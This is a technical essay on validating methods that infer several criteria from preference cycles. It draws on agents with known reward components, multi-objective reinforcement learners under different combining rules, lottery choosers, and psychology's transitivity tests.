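# Testing preference-cycle methods on agents whose reward components are known

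## The inference from cycles to several criteria, and how known agents can test it

A preference cycle is a set of choices in which an agent takes A over B, B over C, and C over A. Economists and psychologists call such preferences intransitive. The standard theory of choice rules them out because it assumes that an agent has a single ranking of the options, and if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. An old explanation holds that the agent has several rankings, each of them consistent, and that combining them produces the cycle. If that is right, an observer could use cycles to work out how many standards an agent applies, and what they are, from its choices alone. Researchers have recently begun to interpret the choices of large language models this way. Nobody can check the results against such a model's true standards, so it makes sense to test the method first on agents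 whose standards the experimenter already knows.

### From a cycle to several criteria

The political scientist Nurmi, in *Institution Design and the Preference Ranking Assumption*, gives an example with three universities. From best to worst, they rank A, B, C on publications, B, C, A on teaching, and C, A, B on external impact. Suppose a judge prefers whichever of two universities ranks higher on most of these criteria. A beats B on publications and impact, B beats C on publications and teaching, and C beats A on teaching and impact. The judge's preferences form a cycle even though the judge made no error in any comparison.

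A criterion is a standard inside an agent by which it ranks options. The judge's criteria are publications, teaching and impact. The combining rule is the procedure that turns several criteria into one choice, and this judge uses a majority vote. The cycle depends on both the criteria and the rule. If the judge had added up points instead, there could be no cycle, because each university would have a total and totals always form a ranking.

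The inference of interest, from a cycle to several criteria, is much less secure than the reverse, because noise can also produce cycles. Three options form three pairs, which allow eight patterns of choice, six of them rankings and two of them cycles. An agent that tosses a fair coin for each pair will therefore produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

For this reason experimenters ask the same question many times and work with rates. Nurmi, following the mathematician Kenneth May, takes "the agent prefers A to B" to mean that the agent picks A more often than B when offered the two. Preferences defined this way need not be transitive, so experimenters have to test whether they are. Two standards are common. Suppose an agent picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that it pick A over C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity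 requires at least 80%, the larger of the two other rates. An agent that picks A over C 60% of the time meets the weak standard but fails the strong one. If it picks A over C only 40% of the time, it fails both, and its majority choices form a cycle.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) point out in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that an agent satisfies strong stochastic transitivity if it has one score for each option, adds independent noise to each score, and picks the higher result. This is true whatever the shape of the noise, so a clear failure of the strong standard is evidence against a single noisy ranking. The strong standard can also reveal several rankings where no cycle appears. For example, an agent that follows the order A, B, C on 60% of occasions and C, A, B on the other 40% always picks A over B, and picks B over C and A over C 60% of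 the time. It fails the strong standard, which requires it to pick A over C 100% of the time. It meets the weak standard, as any agent with two error-free rankings of unequal weight does, because the ranking it uses more often determines its majority choice in every pair.

Ruling out one noisy ranking still does not establish several criteria, because an agent may apply a single criterion in an unusual way. Consider three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes: the first pays 2, 4 or 9, the second 1, 6 or 8, and the third 3, 5 or 7. The average prize is 5 in each. An agent that cares only about money, and picks whichever lottery is more likely to pay the larger prize, will take the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first, since each of those wins in five of the nine possible pairings. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna,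 2018) discusses this effect as the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox. It is debatable whether the example involves only one criterion. *The voting paradox … with a single voter?* (Butler and Blavatskyy, 2020) describes such a chooser as aggregating over attributes of the risky options, much as a society aggregates over voters. The choices themselves cannot settle which description is better, but if the agent was programmed, one can at least inspect the program to see whether it contains one standard or several.

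A further difficulty is that several criteria can fit too many patterns of choice. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler consider an agent that may use different rankings for different sets of options. They note that every pattern of choice then has an explanation, since each set could have its own ranking, and they propose looking for the smallest number of rankings that explains the choices. A similar result in voting theory is that any pattern of pairwise majorities can come from some collection of voters' rankings. Finding that several criteria fit an agent's choices is therefore very weak evidence that the agent uses them.

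The smallest number of criteria also does not determine what those criteria are. Kopylov (2019) objects that the minimal set of rankings in the approach of Kalai and colleagues is not unique, and that the approach does not specify when the agent uses each ranking. In the three-option cycle, the ranking A, B, C accounts for two of the three choices, and any ranking with C above A accounts for the third. Two different rankings would also suffice: B, C, A and any ranking with A above B. Even the smallest number depends on the combining rule that the analyst assumes. If the agent decides by majority vote among equal criteria, the smallest number is three, because two criteria would have to agree on every pair and so could not produce the cycle.

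### Why the question arises for AI

Shard theory, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's account of human values, gives one reason to expect several criteria in a trained system. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), describes values as influences on decisions ("shards") that past rewards have formed and particular contexts activate. For example, when a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward center responds, and whatever thoughts led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke, grow stronger and more likely to return in similar situations. Many such episodes leave a person with many drives, each active only in some settings.

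Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory*, extends the picture to artificial agents that learn from reward. He gives the example of a person who alternates between binge drinking and carefully avoiding the bar, depending on whether alcohol is in view. He also suggests that shards that could bargain perfectly with each other would together behave much like a maximizer of a single blended utility function. In that case, an agent could have many criteria and never cycle, so the absence of cycles would be poor evidence of a single criterion.

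How the drives combine also matters here, and shard theory has no settled account of it. The forum essay *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* describes one version in which each active shard adds its own contribution to the score of every possible action, and the totals determine each action's probability. Adding scores produces no cycles as long as the same shards stay active throughout. A cycle could appear only if the pair on offer changed which shards were active, for instance if comparing A with C activated a drive that comparing A with B did not. The essay describes the definition of shards in reinforcement learning as broad and reports difficulty extracting falsifiable predictions from it. A reliable way of counting criteria would help in deriving such predictions.

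The other reason is a direct observation by Chawla and colleagues, who found that the pairwise choices of seven language models break strong stochastic transitivity in ways that noise around one ranking cannot explain. They propose that each model draws on several consistent rankings, but they mean this as an "as if" description of behavior and make no claim about mechanism. They also concede that the rankings they infer lack independent validation. Claiming that a model contains several criteria would require such validation, which they suggest seeking in the models' reasoning or internal activations.

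### Three kinds of known agent

A known agent is a trained or simulated agent whose criteria or reward components the experimenter knows. A reward component is one of several reward signals that a designer gives an agent, such as one for speed and one for avoiding damage. The designer chooses these components, but each may or may not become one of the agent's criteria, which are the standards it ends up using.

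Simulation gives the cleanest ground truth. The agent is a formula, for example three rankings and a rule for drawing one of them at each choice, and a computer generates the choices. The experimenter knows the answer exactly because the agent consists of nothing but the formula. Chawla and colleagues checked their procedure this way, on artificial data from the same statistical model they then fitted. However, this kind of check favors the method. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, a guide for psychologists, call even a successful recovery a best-case scenario, because the process behind real behavior is probably more complicated than any model a researcher would write.

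Designers can also establish ground truth by building a learning agent with separate parts trained on separate rewards. A network might have one output for each reward component and a fixed rule for adding the outputs. The experimenter can check a test's answer against each output, though a part may have learned its reward badly. Such an agent is also less like the eventual target, a general-purpose language model, whose builders don't set aside one part for honesty and another for politeness.

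The third kind of ground truth is the training signal. The experimenter knows which rewards the agent received and assumes the agent's criteria match them. Of the three kinds, this is the closest to studying a real language model, but it is also the weakest, as a small maze-solving network shows.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network trained by reinforcement learning to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. The reward was very simple, but during training the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top-right corner instead.

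The group examined this in two ways, one of which was a behavioral test, which uses only the agent's choices. They took about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the corner split at some square, and tried to predict which path the network would take. Their predictions used three distances, such as the distance from that square to the cheese. They were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The network's switching between goals therefore depended partly on the layout and was not simply random.

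An interventional test changes the options or something inside the agent and measures how the choices change. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels (grids of activations partway through the network) that appeared to track the cheese's position, and overwrote their activations with values from a different maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was elsewhere in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels influence the choice mainly, but not entirely, through the cheese's position. The group also found signs of other cheese-related mechanisms they had not located. They identified no corresponding channels for the corner, and the evidence for that second goal is behavioral.

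Suppose a test returns "two criteria" for this network. That result is a false alarm when scored against the training signal, which had one component, but it looks correct given the network's behavior. The opposite mismatch is also possible. If two reward components always rise and fall together during training, a network may learn one standard that serves for both, and a correct result of "one" would be marked wrong. These mismatches can occur because the experimenter knows the rewards, while the test estimates the agent's criteria. Experimenters can try to identify those criteria by examining the agent's internals, as Mini and colleagues did, but this replaces a known answer with another inference.

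### How to score a validation

When an agent's true criteria are known, a test can be scored on count recovery, which is whether it returns the right number of criteria, and on identity recovery, which is whether it returns the right content for them. Because of the non-uniqueness that Kopylov describes, a test can get the count right and the content wrong. For example, if an agent was built to care about speed and damage, a test might return two mixtures of speed and damage. The count would be correct, but the result would mislead anyone who wanted to know what the agent cares about. A test also returns its criteria in no particular order, so the experimenter has to pair each one with the true criterion it most resembles before scoring identity.

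On the simpler question of whether an agent has one criterion or several, the test can wrongly flag an agent with one or miss an agent with several. Its sensitivity is the share of several-criteria agents that it detects, and its specificity is the share of single-criterion agents that it correctly passes. A validation that includes only agents with several criteria measures the test's sensitivity but not its specificity. The single-criterion agents should include difficult ones, in particular very noisy choosers and choosers like the lottery player above. An agent with one ranking and no noise will never cycle, so correctly passing it is little evidence of the test's specificity.

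Computational psychologists use a procedure for this called model recovery. As Wilson and Collins describe it, researchers list the candidate explanations of the behavior, simulate data from each, fit every candidate to every simulated data set, and record which one fits best. They put the results in a table called the confusion matrix, which gives the probability that data from one candidate are best fit by another. If the method worked perfectly, each candidate would be the best fit to its own data and to no other candidate's.

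Their worked example compares five models of a person choosing between two slot machines over 1,000 trials. The machines pay out with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. The simplest model chooses at random, and the most complex learns from rewards and also tends to repeat past choices. They selected the best model with the Bayesian information criterion, which favors good fit but penalizes each adjustable parameter. When the simulated choosers were fairly noisy, the criterion always identified data generated by the random model, but it identified data generated by the most complex model only 30% of the time.

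Even so, a verdict of "complex" is more trustworthy than a verdict of "random". When the random model won, the chance that it had produced the data was only 54%, because data from other models were often classified as "random" too. When the complex model won, the chance was 97%. Wilson and Collins calculate these figures with Bayes' rule, assuming that all five models are equally common to begin with, and recommend reporting them next to the confusion matrix. A method that counts criteria may well behave the same way if it penalizes each extra criterion. It would miss many agents with several criteria, so a verdict of "one" would deserve less confidence than a verdict of "three".

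Recovery also depends on the agents being tested. When Wilson and Collins made their simulated choosers less noisy, the models became much easier to tell apart. Wilson and Collins advise matching the simulations to the range of behavior in the real data. A counting method that works on agents with little noise in their choices may fail on a noisier language model. In another Wilson and Collins simulation, the chooser was biased toward one side, and leaving that bias out of the fitted model distorted the estimates of all the other parameters. Language models have a similar sensitivity to which option comes first.

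Model comparison can only pick the best of the candidates on the list, and a confusion matrix does not remove this limit. If the list contains "one noisy ranking" and "several rankings" but nothing like the lottery player, the lottery player will still be classified as one of the two. Wilson and Collins therefore ask researchers to also simulate the winning model and check whether it reproduces the important patterns in the original behavior. They cite a case in which a model that repeats past choices fitted the data better than its rival but could not reproduce the behavior at all, because its choices did not depend on rewards.

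The step from a test's error rates to the trust its verdicts deserve depends on how common several-criteria agents are. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, and that 30% of the models it will examine have several criteria. Out of 1,000 models the results would be these:

| | Several criteria | One criterion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test raises an alarm | 270 | 140 | 410 |
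| Test raises no alarm | 30 | 560 | 590 |

Of the 410 alarms, 270 (about 66%) are correct, and the other 140 flag models that have only one criterion. If just 10% of models had several criteria, only a third of the test's alarms would be correct. Nobody knows the actual proportion among frontier models, so any estimate of how reliable an alarm is depends on a guess about that proportion.

False alarms reduce the share of alarms that are correct, and small trials cannot bound the false-alarm rate tightly. Suppose a test on 40 single-criterion control agents produces no false alarms. If the true false-alarm rate were *f*, the probability of this result would be (1 − *f*)^40, which falls to 5% only when *f* reaches about 7.2%. The result is therefore still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a false-alarm rate of roughly 7%. In the earlier population, where 30% of models have several criteria,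 the rate would have to be below about 4.3% for 90% of alarms to be correct, with sensitivity unchanged. Supporting that would take 69 controls with no false alarms. The calculation assumes that the controls are independent draws from the relevant kind of agent. Forty copies of one small network, trained from different random starting points, are much less informative than forty different agents.

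No published study appears to have trained agents on known rewards, elicited preference cycles from them, and scored both the number and the content of the inferred criteria against single-criterion controls. Chawla and colleagues have a method for cycles and simulated data to check it on. Mini and colleagues have a trained agent and access to its internals, but they did not look for preference cycles. The existing evidence is partial in this way, and most of the experiments behind it had some other purpose.

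## A multi-objective reinforcement learner under four combining rules

An ordinary reinforcement learner receives one number after each action and learns behavior that makes the long-run total large. The standard model of its situation is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) sets out a multi-objective version, in which the reward function returns several numbers instead of one and the rest stays the same.

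A policy is a rule that assigns actions to states. In a multi-objective process each policy has several long-run values, one for each reward component, and usually no policy is best on all of them. The designer therefore has to add a combining rule. This makes the setting a good first test bed, because an experimenter can hold the rewards fixed and change only the rule. Suppose a delivery robot can take three routes with these values:

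| Route | Speed | Safety | Power saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

### Weighted sums

With weights of 0.5 for speed, 0.3 for safety and 0.2 for power, routes A, B and C score 2.3, 1.8 and 1.9. The robot prefers A to C, C to B, and A to B.

No other weights could make the robot's preferences cycle. If S(X) is the weighted sum of route X's values, a robot that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would need S(A) > S(B) > S(C) > S(A), which is impossible. This holds for any number of components. It also holds for any other rule that gives each option a score that doesn't depend on which other options are available.

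The proof requires the weights to stay the same in all three comparisons. If the robot reverses them to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the scores for A, B and C become 1.7, 2.1 and 2.2. A robot that uses the original weights for A against C, and the reversed weights for the other two pairs, picks A over C, C over B, and B over A. An agent that fits the additive version of shard theory could produce a cycle this way.

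Engineers call the fixed weighted sum linear scalarization. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as the most common way to specify preferences before training, mainly because it lets standard single-reward algorithms work unchanged. A test based on cycles will therefore find no cycles in the most common kind of multi-objective agent, however many reward components it has.

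### Majorities of components

If the robot instead prefers whichever route is better on most components, its preferences form a cycle. B beats A on safety and power, C beats B on speed and power, and A beats C on speed and safety. The values are the same as before, so the cycle is entirely due to the rule.

Weighting the components prevents cycles if the robot averages their values, but not necessarily if it compares two routes by adding up the weights of the components on which each wins. Under the second rule, B beats A if speed has less than half the total weight, C beats B if safety does, and A beats C if power does. The robot therefore cycles whenever every component has less than half the weight, for example at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

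This distinction resolves an apparent conflict between the proof above and *Back to Blackwell* (2026). In that paper, Zhang, Yu and colleagues write that cycles commonly come from inconsistent rankings along one objective or from merging several objectives into a single metric. They study language models that judge responses in pairs. In their formal model, the judge returns, for each objective, the probability that one response beats the other. Averaging those probabilities averages wins, so it can create cycles. Reward-model ensembles that vote can create them for the same reason.

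Zhang and colleagues also found that asking the judge about each objective separately reduces cycles but does not eliminate them. A cycle in an overall verdict may therefore come from inconsistency within one named objective. A cycle that arises this way is not evidence of a second criterion, unless the named objective itself contains two criteria.

### Priorities with a threshold

Two components are enough for a cycle if the agent gives one of them priority but ignores small differences in it. Suppose a robot chooses between routes with speed and safety values A = (3, 1), B = (2, 2) and C = (1, 3). It picks the faster route if the speeds differ by more than 1, and the safer route otherwise. It therefore picks B over A and C over B, because each pair differs in speed by exactly 1. But it picks A over C, completing the cycle, because the two speed differences it ignored add up to 2.

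Economists call this rule a lexicographic semiorder. Manzini and Mariotti (2009), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, define it with an ordered list of scoring functions and a threshold. The agent goes down the list to the first function on which the two options' scores differ by more than the threshold, and takes the option with the higher score. The psychologist Amos Tversky came up with the idea and used it to explain cyclic choices between gambles.

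Manzini and Mariotti extend the rule to larger sets by elimination. At each step, the agent discards every option that falls short of a remaining option by more than the threshold. Offered all three routes, the robot first discards C, which is too slow compared with A, and then picks B over A on safety. If A were absent, however, it would pick C over B. An agent with a fixed score for each route would never make this reversal. Offering all three options therefore gives an experimenter a check that pairs alone do not provide.

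Published reinforcement learners use two kinds of threshold, fixed thresholds and slack, and only one of them allows the cycle. Tercan and Prabhu illustrate the difference with two travelers. One wants to arrive within 30 minutes, which is a fixed threshold. The other accepts a trip up to 20% slower than the fastest possible, which is slack.

With a fixed threshold, the agent treats all values above the threshold as equal to it. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) writes this as min(τ, Q), where Q is the estimated value of an action and τ is the threshold. If the threshold for speed is 2, the routes become (2, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3), and the robot ranks them B, A, C. Because the agent clips each route's values separately, the result is always a single ranking.

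Which routes are acceptable depends on the best option available. With a slack of 1 on speed, B is acceptable compared with A, and C compared with B, but C is not acceptable compared with A. Safety then decides among the acceptable routes, which produces the cycle above.

Whether a slack-based learner cycles depends on where the slack applies. One algorithm that Tercan and Prabhu describe measures slack from the best value in each state. If every pair of routes is a separate state, that learner should make the three cyclic choices. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead defines slack on the value of the whole policy. Suppose one environment offers the three pairs equally often. The fastest policy picks A over B, B over C and A over C, for a total speed of 8. An average slack of 1 lets the robot give up 3 points of speed in total, and each point given up adds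 one point of safety. The cyclic policy gives up only 2 points, so it could be safer and is not optimal. One optimal policy picks B over A, B over C and C over A, which is an ordinary ranking. None of the other optimal policies cycles either, so training this way would not produce a cycling agent.

No one appears to have published a test of a lexicographic learner for preference cycles. Tercan and Prabhu's experiments measure whether agents satisfy their objectives, and the results should caution anyone who plans to use such learners as known agents. In one of their mazes, the agent must reach a goal and, as a lower priority, avoid bad tiles. An older method, thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, cannot do both. The agent is rewarded for the goal only on arrival, so discounting keeps the value of every earlier move below the threshold and the agent ignores the tiles. Without discounting,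 every move already has the full threshold value, so the agent has no reason to go to the goal.

In this maze, only 4 of 10 training runs of Tercan and Prabhu's own algorithm produced a policy that succeeded in 90% of 100 episodes. In a maze where avoiding the tiles came first and speed second, 7 of 10 did. The experimenter therefore has to check that the trained agent follows the intended rule, for instance on pairs where the right choice is obvious, before attributing a wrong answer to a criterion-counting test.

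Their third experiment would adapt well to such a study. In Fruit Tree Navigation, an agent walks down a binary tree five levels deep to one of 32 fruits, each with its own six nutrient values. An experimenter could close off all but two fruits at a time, record which one the agent reaches, and compare the choices with the known values.

### One component at random

An agent can also draw one component at random for each choice and follow only that component. In the three-component example, speed ranks the routes A, C, B, safety ranks them B, A, C, and power ranks them C, B, A. If each component is equally likely, the robot picks B over A two-thirds of the time, because safety and power both favor B. It also picks C over B and A over C two-thirds of the time. The majority choices therefore form a cycle, even though each individual choice follows a consistent ranking.

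Asking about each pair only once would hardly reveal this. The robot would show the expected cycle in 8 of 27 rounds and the reverse cycle in 1 of 27, or one-third of rounds in total, compared with a quarter for a coin tosser. They differ in direction, since the coin tosser produces the two cycles equally often.

Two-thirds is also the highest rate that all three links of a cycle can reach at once when an agent draws at random from a set of rankings. Any ranking agrees with at most two of the three links, so the three rates add up to at most 2. An agent that follows the majority rule or the slack rule without error has rates that add up to 3, so random drawing cannot explain its choices.

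When the choice rate is exactly two-thirds on every link, the rates identify the rankings completely, because only three rankings agree with two of the links and each must have a probability of one-third. This is the only one of the four rules for which pairwise choices alone show how many rankings there are and what they are. Even here, the choices reveal only the order of the routes on each component, not the reward values.

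A little noise can break this result. If noise lowers each link's rate to 60%, the rates add up to 1.8, and rankings that agree with only one link must account for a fifth of the draws. Sets of four, five or six rankings can then fit the rates exactly, but the three true rankings alone cannot. A test has to model the noise separately, or it will count the noise as extra criteria.

Butler and Pogrebna point out a further check on agents that draw rankings at random. Such an agent picks an option from the full set only if the drawn ranking puts it above both rivals, so it cannot pick the option more often from three than it does against either rival alone. Each route here loses to one of its rivals two-thirds of the time, so the agent can pick none of them more than a third of the time from the full set. With three routes, it must therefore pick each exactly a third of the time. The slack agent,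 by contrast, always picks B from the full set.

### One criterion that cycles

The lottery player from the previous section can serve as a control because it has only one criterion but still cycles. It picks whichever lottery is more likely to pay more. Among {2, 4, 9}, {1, 6, 8} and {3, 5, 7}, each lottery beats the next with probability 5/9, and the last beats the first with the same probability.

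An experimenter could train this agent with a single reward of 1 if the chosen lottery pays more than the rejected one and 0 otherwise. Choosing along the cycle earns 5/9 on average and choosing against it earns 4/9, so a successful learner will cycle. Butler and Pogrebna describe a realistic version of this incentive, in which a fund manager rewards the broker whose portfolio outperforms the others. A second control uses the same lotteries but rewards the agent with the amount paid. The lotteries have equal averages, so this agent has no reason to prefer one over another, and any cycles it shows are noise.

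This does not contradict the proof about fixed scores, because the reward depends on the rejected lottery as well as the chosen one. More generally, Skalse and Abate note that any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal for some single reward function. When the pair on offer is part of the state, an agent that cycles with perfect consistency follows such a policy, and a reward of 1 for each of its three choices would train it. A cycle therefore cannot show that an agent was trained on more than one reward component.

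The lotteries also complicate tests of noisy agents. An agent that imagines one draw from each lottery and picks the one with the larger imagined payment will choose along the cycle in 5/9 of cases. It therefore violates even weak stochastic transitivity, though it has one score per option with independent noise. Such agents are guaranteed to satisfy strong stochastic transitivity only if the noise has the same distribution for every option, and here the distribution differs between lotteries.

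Every set of imagined draws also ranks the three lotteries, so this agent behaves exactly like one that draws rankings at random. A method that fits mixtures of rankings would report several rankings, which would describe the choices correctly but give the wrong number of criteria.

Butler and Pogrebna cite a proof by Steinhaus and Trybula that the weakest link in a cycle produced by independent draws of this kind cannot exceed about 61.8%, so a cycle with every link at two-thirds could not come from such draws. Weaker cycles remain ambiguous, and they take more repetitions to detect. A standard test with 80% power needs about 630 repetitions per pair to distinguish 5/9 from a coin toss, compared with about 70 for two-thirds.

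### Several objectives without a cycle

Skalse and Abate ask which multi-objective tasks a designer could replace with a single reward function. They define a multi-objective task by a rule that ranks all policies, possibly with ties, based on their values on each component. A single reward expresses the task if it produces the same ranking. The whole ranking must match, not just the best policy, because learners in complex environments seldom find the best policy and have to choose well among the others.

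Their theorem is that a single reward can do this only if some weighted sum of the original rewards can. It resembles a result by the economist John Harsanyi, who showed that under certain conditions a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

Suppose the robot judges each two-component route by its worst component. B = (2, 2) scores 2, while A = (3, 1) and C = (1, 3) each score 1, so B ranks first and the other two tie. No weighted sum can reproduce this ranking, because B's weighted score is always exactly halfway between those of A and C. If A and C tie, B must tie with them.

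Skalse and Abate prove that, apart from degenerate cases, a single reward of the standard kind also cannot replace the several objectives of an agent that uses one of three other rules: strict priority among the components, counting how many components reach a target, and maximizing one component once another has reached its target. But each rule ranks policies, so none can produce a cycle. These agents would test sensitivity better than weighted-sum agents, because nobody could object that they have only one objective.

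Skalse and Abate observe that a worst-component agent's best action may depend on the rewards it has already collected, so tests need to account for its earlier choices. Suppose the robot chooses repeatedly between A and C within one episode. After taking A, it has 3 for speed and 1 for safety. Another A would leave its worst total at 2, while C would raise it to 4, so it takes C. Its totals are then equal, and it is indifferent again. It would choose each option 50% of the time and appear to choose at random, even though it follows a precise rule. The experimenter can avoid this problem by starting a new episode for each question, or can record the order of the choices and look for the alternation.

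### Recovering the rewards from choices

The closest thing to a known-agent test of a threshold rule comes from Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*. Their method, LORI, takes pairwise choices and estimates a prioritized list of rewards. For each reward r, it sets the probability that option x is significantly better than option y at

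1 / (1 + exp(−α(r(x) − r(y) − ε))),

where ε is the difference that counts as significant and α controls the noise. If neither option is significantly better, the next reward on the list decides.

Within this model, cycles distinguish agents with one reward from agents with two. With a single reward, if x beats y by more than ε and y beats z by more than ε, then x beats z by more than 2ε, so no cycle can form. With two rewards, Hüyük and colleagues give an example with options (−0.6, 2), (0, 0) and (0.6, −2), setting α and ε to 1. If a coin toss breaks the remaining ties, the first option beats the second 53% of the time, the second beats the third 53% of the time, and the third beats the first 56% of the time. However, the model does not include the lottery chooser, so the distinction holds only for agents that fit the model.

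Hüyük and colleagues tested LORI on simulated experts who compared cancer treatments. One expert had two rewards, the first for keeping the white blood cell count above a limit and the second for shrinking the tumor. After learning from 1,000 comparisons, LORI with two rewards predicted new choices with 92.4% accuracy, compared with 89.1% for a method with one reward. The advantage is modest, since LORI's accuracy varied by about 2.7 points between runs.

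A second simulated expert had only one reward, a weighted sum of the two measures. For this expert, LORI with two rewards reached a predictive accuracy of 96.9%, and the single-reward method reached 97.0%. An analyst who started with two rewards and looked only at accuracy would therefore not have learned that the second was unnecessary.

In a third simulation, the agent had ten rewards in order of priority, but the fit stopped improving once the model had seven, even with 10,000 comparisons. The lowest priorities affect choices only when all the higher ones are nearly tied, which is so rare that noise hides their effect. An analyst who used the fit to count the rewards would have missed three. These experiments measured the accuracy of the predicted choices, not how well each inferred reward matched its true counterpart, so they provide little evidence about whether the method can identify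 the individual rewards.

### How many criteria the choices require

LORI assumes a particular rule. An analyst who does not know the rule might instead look for the fewest rankings that explain the choices. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) proves that with N options, N − 1 rankings are always enough, even if the data include choices from every possible set.

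Let b be the agent's choice from the full set. The proof uses one ranking for each other option, with that option first and b second. If the agent picks an option other than b from a smaller set, the ranking with that option first explains the choice. If it picks b from a smaller set, at least one other option is missing, and b is the best available option in the ranking that puts the missing option first.

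For three options the answer can therefore only be one or two. Applied to the agents in this section, the count comes out as follows:

| Agent | Criteria built in | Pairwise choices | Fewest rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 3 | Ranking A, C, B | 1 |
| Majority of components | 3 | Cycle | 2 |
| Fixed threshold for speed, then safety | 2 | Ranking B, A, C | 1 |
| Slack on speed, then safety | 2 | Cycle | 2 |
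| Random component | 3 | Cycle in majority choices | 2 |
| Likelier-to-pay-more lottery | 1 | Cycle | 2 |

The count is right only for the slack agent. Even there, the agent's three choices don't determine which rankings it has, because six different pairs of rankings fit those choices and only one is the true pair.

Adding more options does not help if the agent still chooses from pairs. In each pair, the chosen option comes first in either a given ranking or its exact reverse, so these two rankings account for any pattern of pairwise choices among any number of options. By this measure, an agent with fifty criteria that cycles among a thousand options still gets a count of two.

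Choices from larger sets carry more information, but the count of rankings needed to explain them can be far too high. Kalai and colleagues prove that as the number of options, N, grows, the share of possible choice patterns that need fewer than N − 1 rankings shrinks to zero. We should therefore expect a large count from an agent that chooses without any system.

Some simple agents also get large counts. A guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake uses one ranking, by size, but explaining the choices takes log₂ N rankings for N slices, or ten for 1,024. With 100 candidates, a voter who always picks the median one on a left–right scale needs more than 40 rankings and at most 91. The count can also be too low. Kalai and colleagues describe an agent with two goals that maximizes the first as long as the result is good enough by that goal's own standard, and otherwise maximizes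 the second. A single ranking explains all of this agent's choices, much as it does for the robot with a fixed threshold.

The number of criteria needed also depends on how finely each one may distinguish the options. Manzini and Mariotti consider criteria that only sort options into good, neutral and bad, with good options beating bad ones. They show that, for finite data, a list of these crude criteria can reproduce any choices that finer threshold criteria can. With crude criteria, the slack robot's choices take three instead of two. Under the first, A is good and C is bad; under the second, B is good and A is bad; and under the third, C is good and B is bad. The robot's choices are equally consistent with two finer criteria and three crude ones.

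Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, study theories in which several "selves", each with its own utility function, jointly determine a choice. They show that even when the rule for combining the selves is fully specified, such a theory typically has no testable implications unless the researcher limits the number of selves, because with enough selves it can fit any pattern of choices.

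To measure how many criteria are enough, they count violations of a consistency condition, which says that an option chosen from a set should also be chosen from any subset that contains it. The slack robot violates it by picking B from all three routes but C when only B and C are available. An earlier version, Ambrus and Rozen (2008), *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models*, finds that under an additional assumption about scale, at most five "reasons" (criteria) are generally needed for every "mistake" (violation). An agent with ten violations could therefore be explained with fifty criteria or fewer, whatever actually caused the violations. The result covers rules that can combine utilities differently depending on the available options, but not a fixed weighted sum, which cannot explain even one violation.

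Limiting the number of objectives from the data is also computationally hard. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let an expert answer that two options are incomparable because each is better on some objective. This gives direct evidence of a conflict without waiting for a cycle. But they assume the number of objectives is known, as work on multi-objective learning commonly does, and note that finding the smallest number that fits a given set of such comparisons is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. The smallest number can also be wrong. None of the three original routes is better than another on all components, so an expert would call every pair incomparable. Two objectives would be enough to explain those answers, although the routes have three.

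A validation study must therefore report each criterion count with the combining rule it assumes and the largest number of criteria it allows. Experimenters can measure how much the assumed rule matters by analyzing the same known agent under both the rule they built in and a different one. If a majority-vote agent with three components yields three criteria under the correct rule but two under a threshold rule, the method's count for an opaque model will depend on a guess about how that model combines its criteria.

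## Simulated and human choosers in psychology's tests of transitivity

Psychologists have argued for more than fifty years about when cyclic choices reflect cyclic preferences. They cannot observe which criteria a person uses or how the person combines them, and people often answer the same question differently on different days, so the tests must also account for noise. Most of the evidence comes from people, but one side of the dispute has also tried the tests on simulated choosers. Researchers now apply some of the same tests to language models.

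### Tversky's gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce preference cycles. He built five gambles that each paid one prize or nothing. Gamble A paid $5.00 with probability 7/24. Each later gamble lowered the prize by 25 cents and raised the probability by 1/24, so gamble E paid $4.00 with probability 11/24. Each gamble's card gave the prize as a number but showed the probability only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in probability were hard to judge.

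Tversky expected some people to ignore these small differences in probability and take the larger prize when the gambles were neighbors, but to choose by probability when the gambles were far apart. This is the slack rule from the previous section, with probability as the priority. Someone who follows it chooses A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, but E over A.

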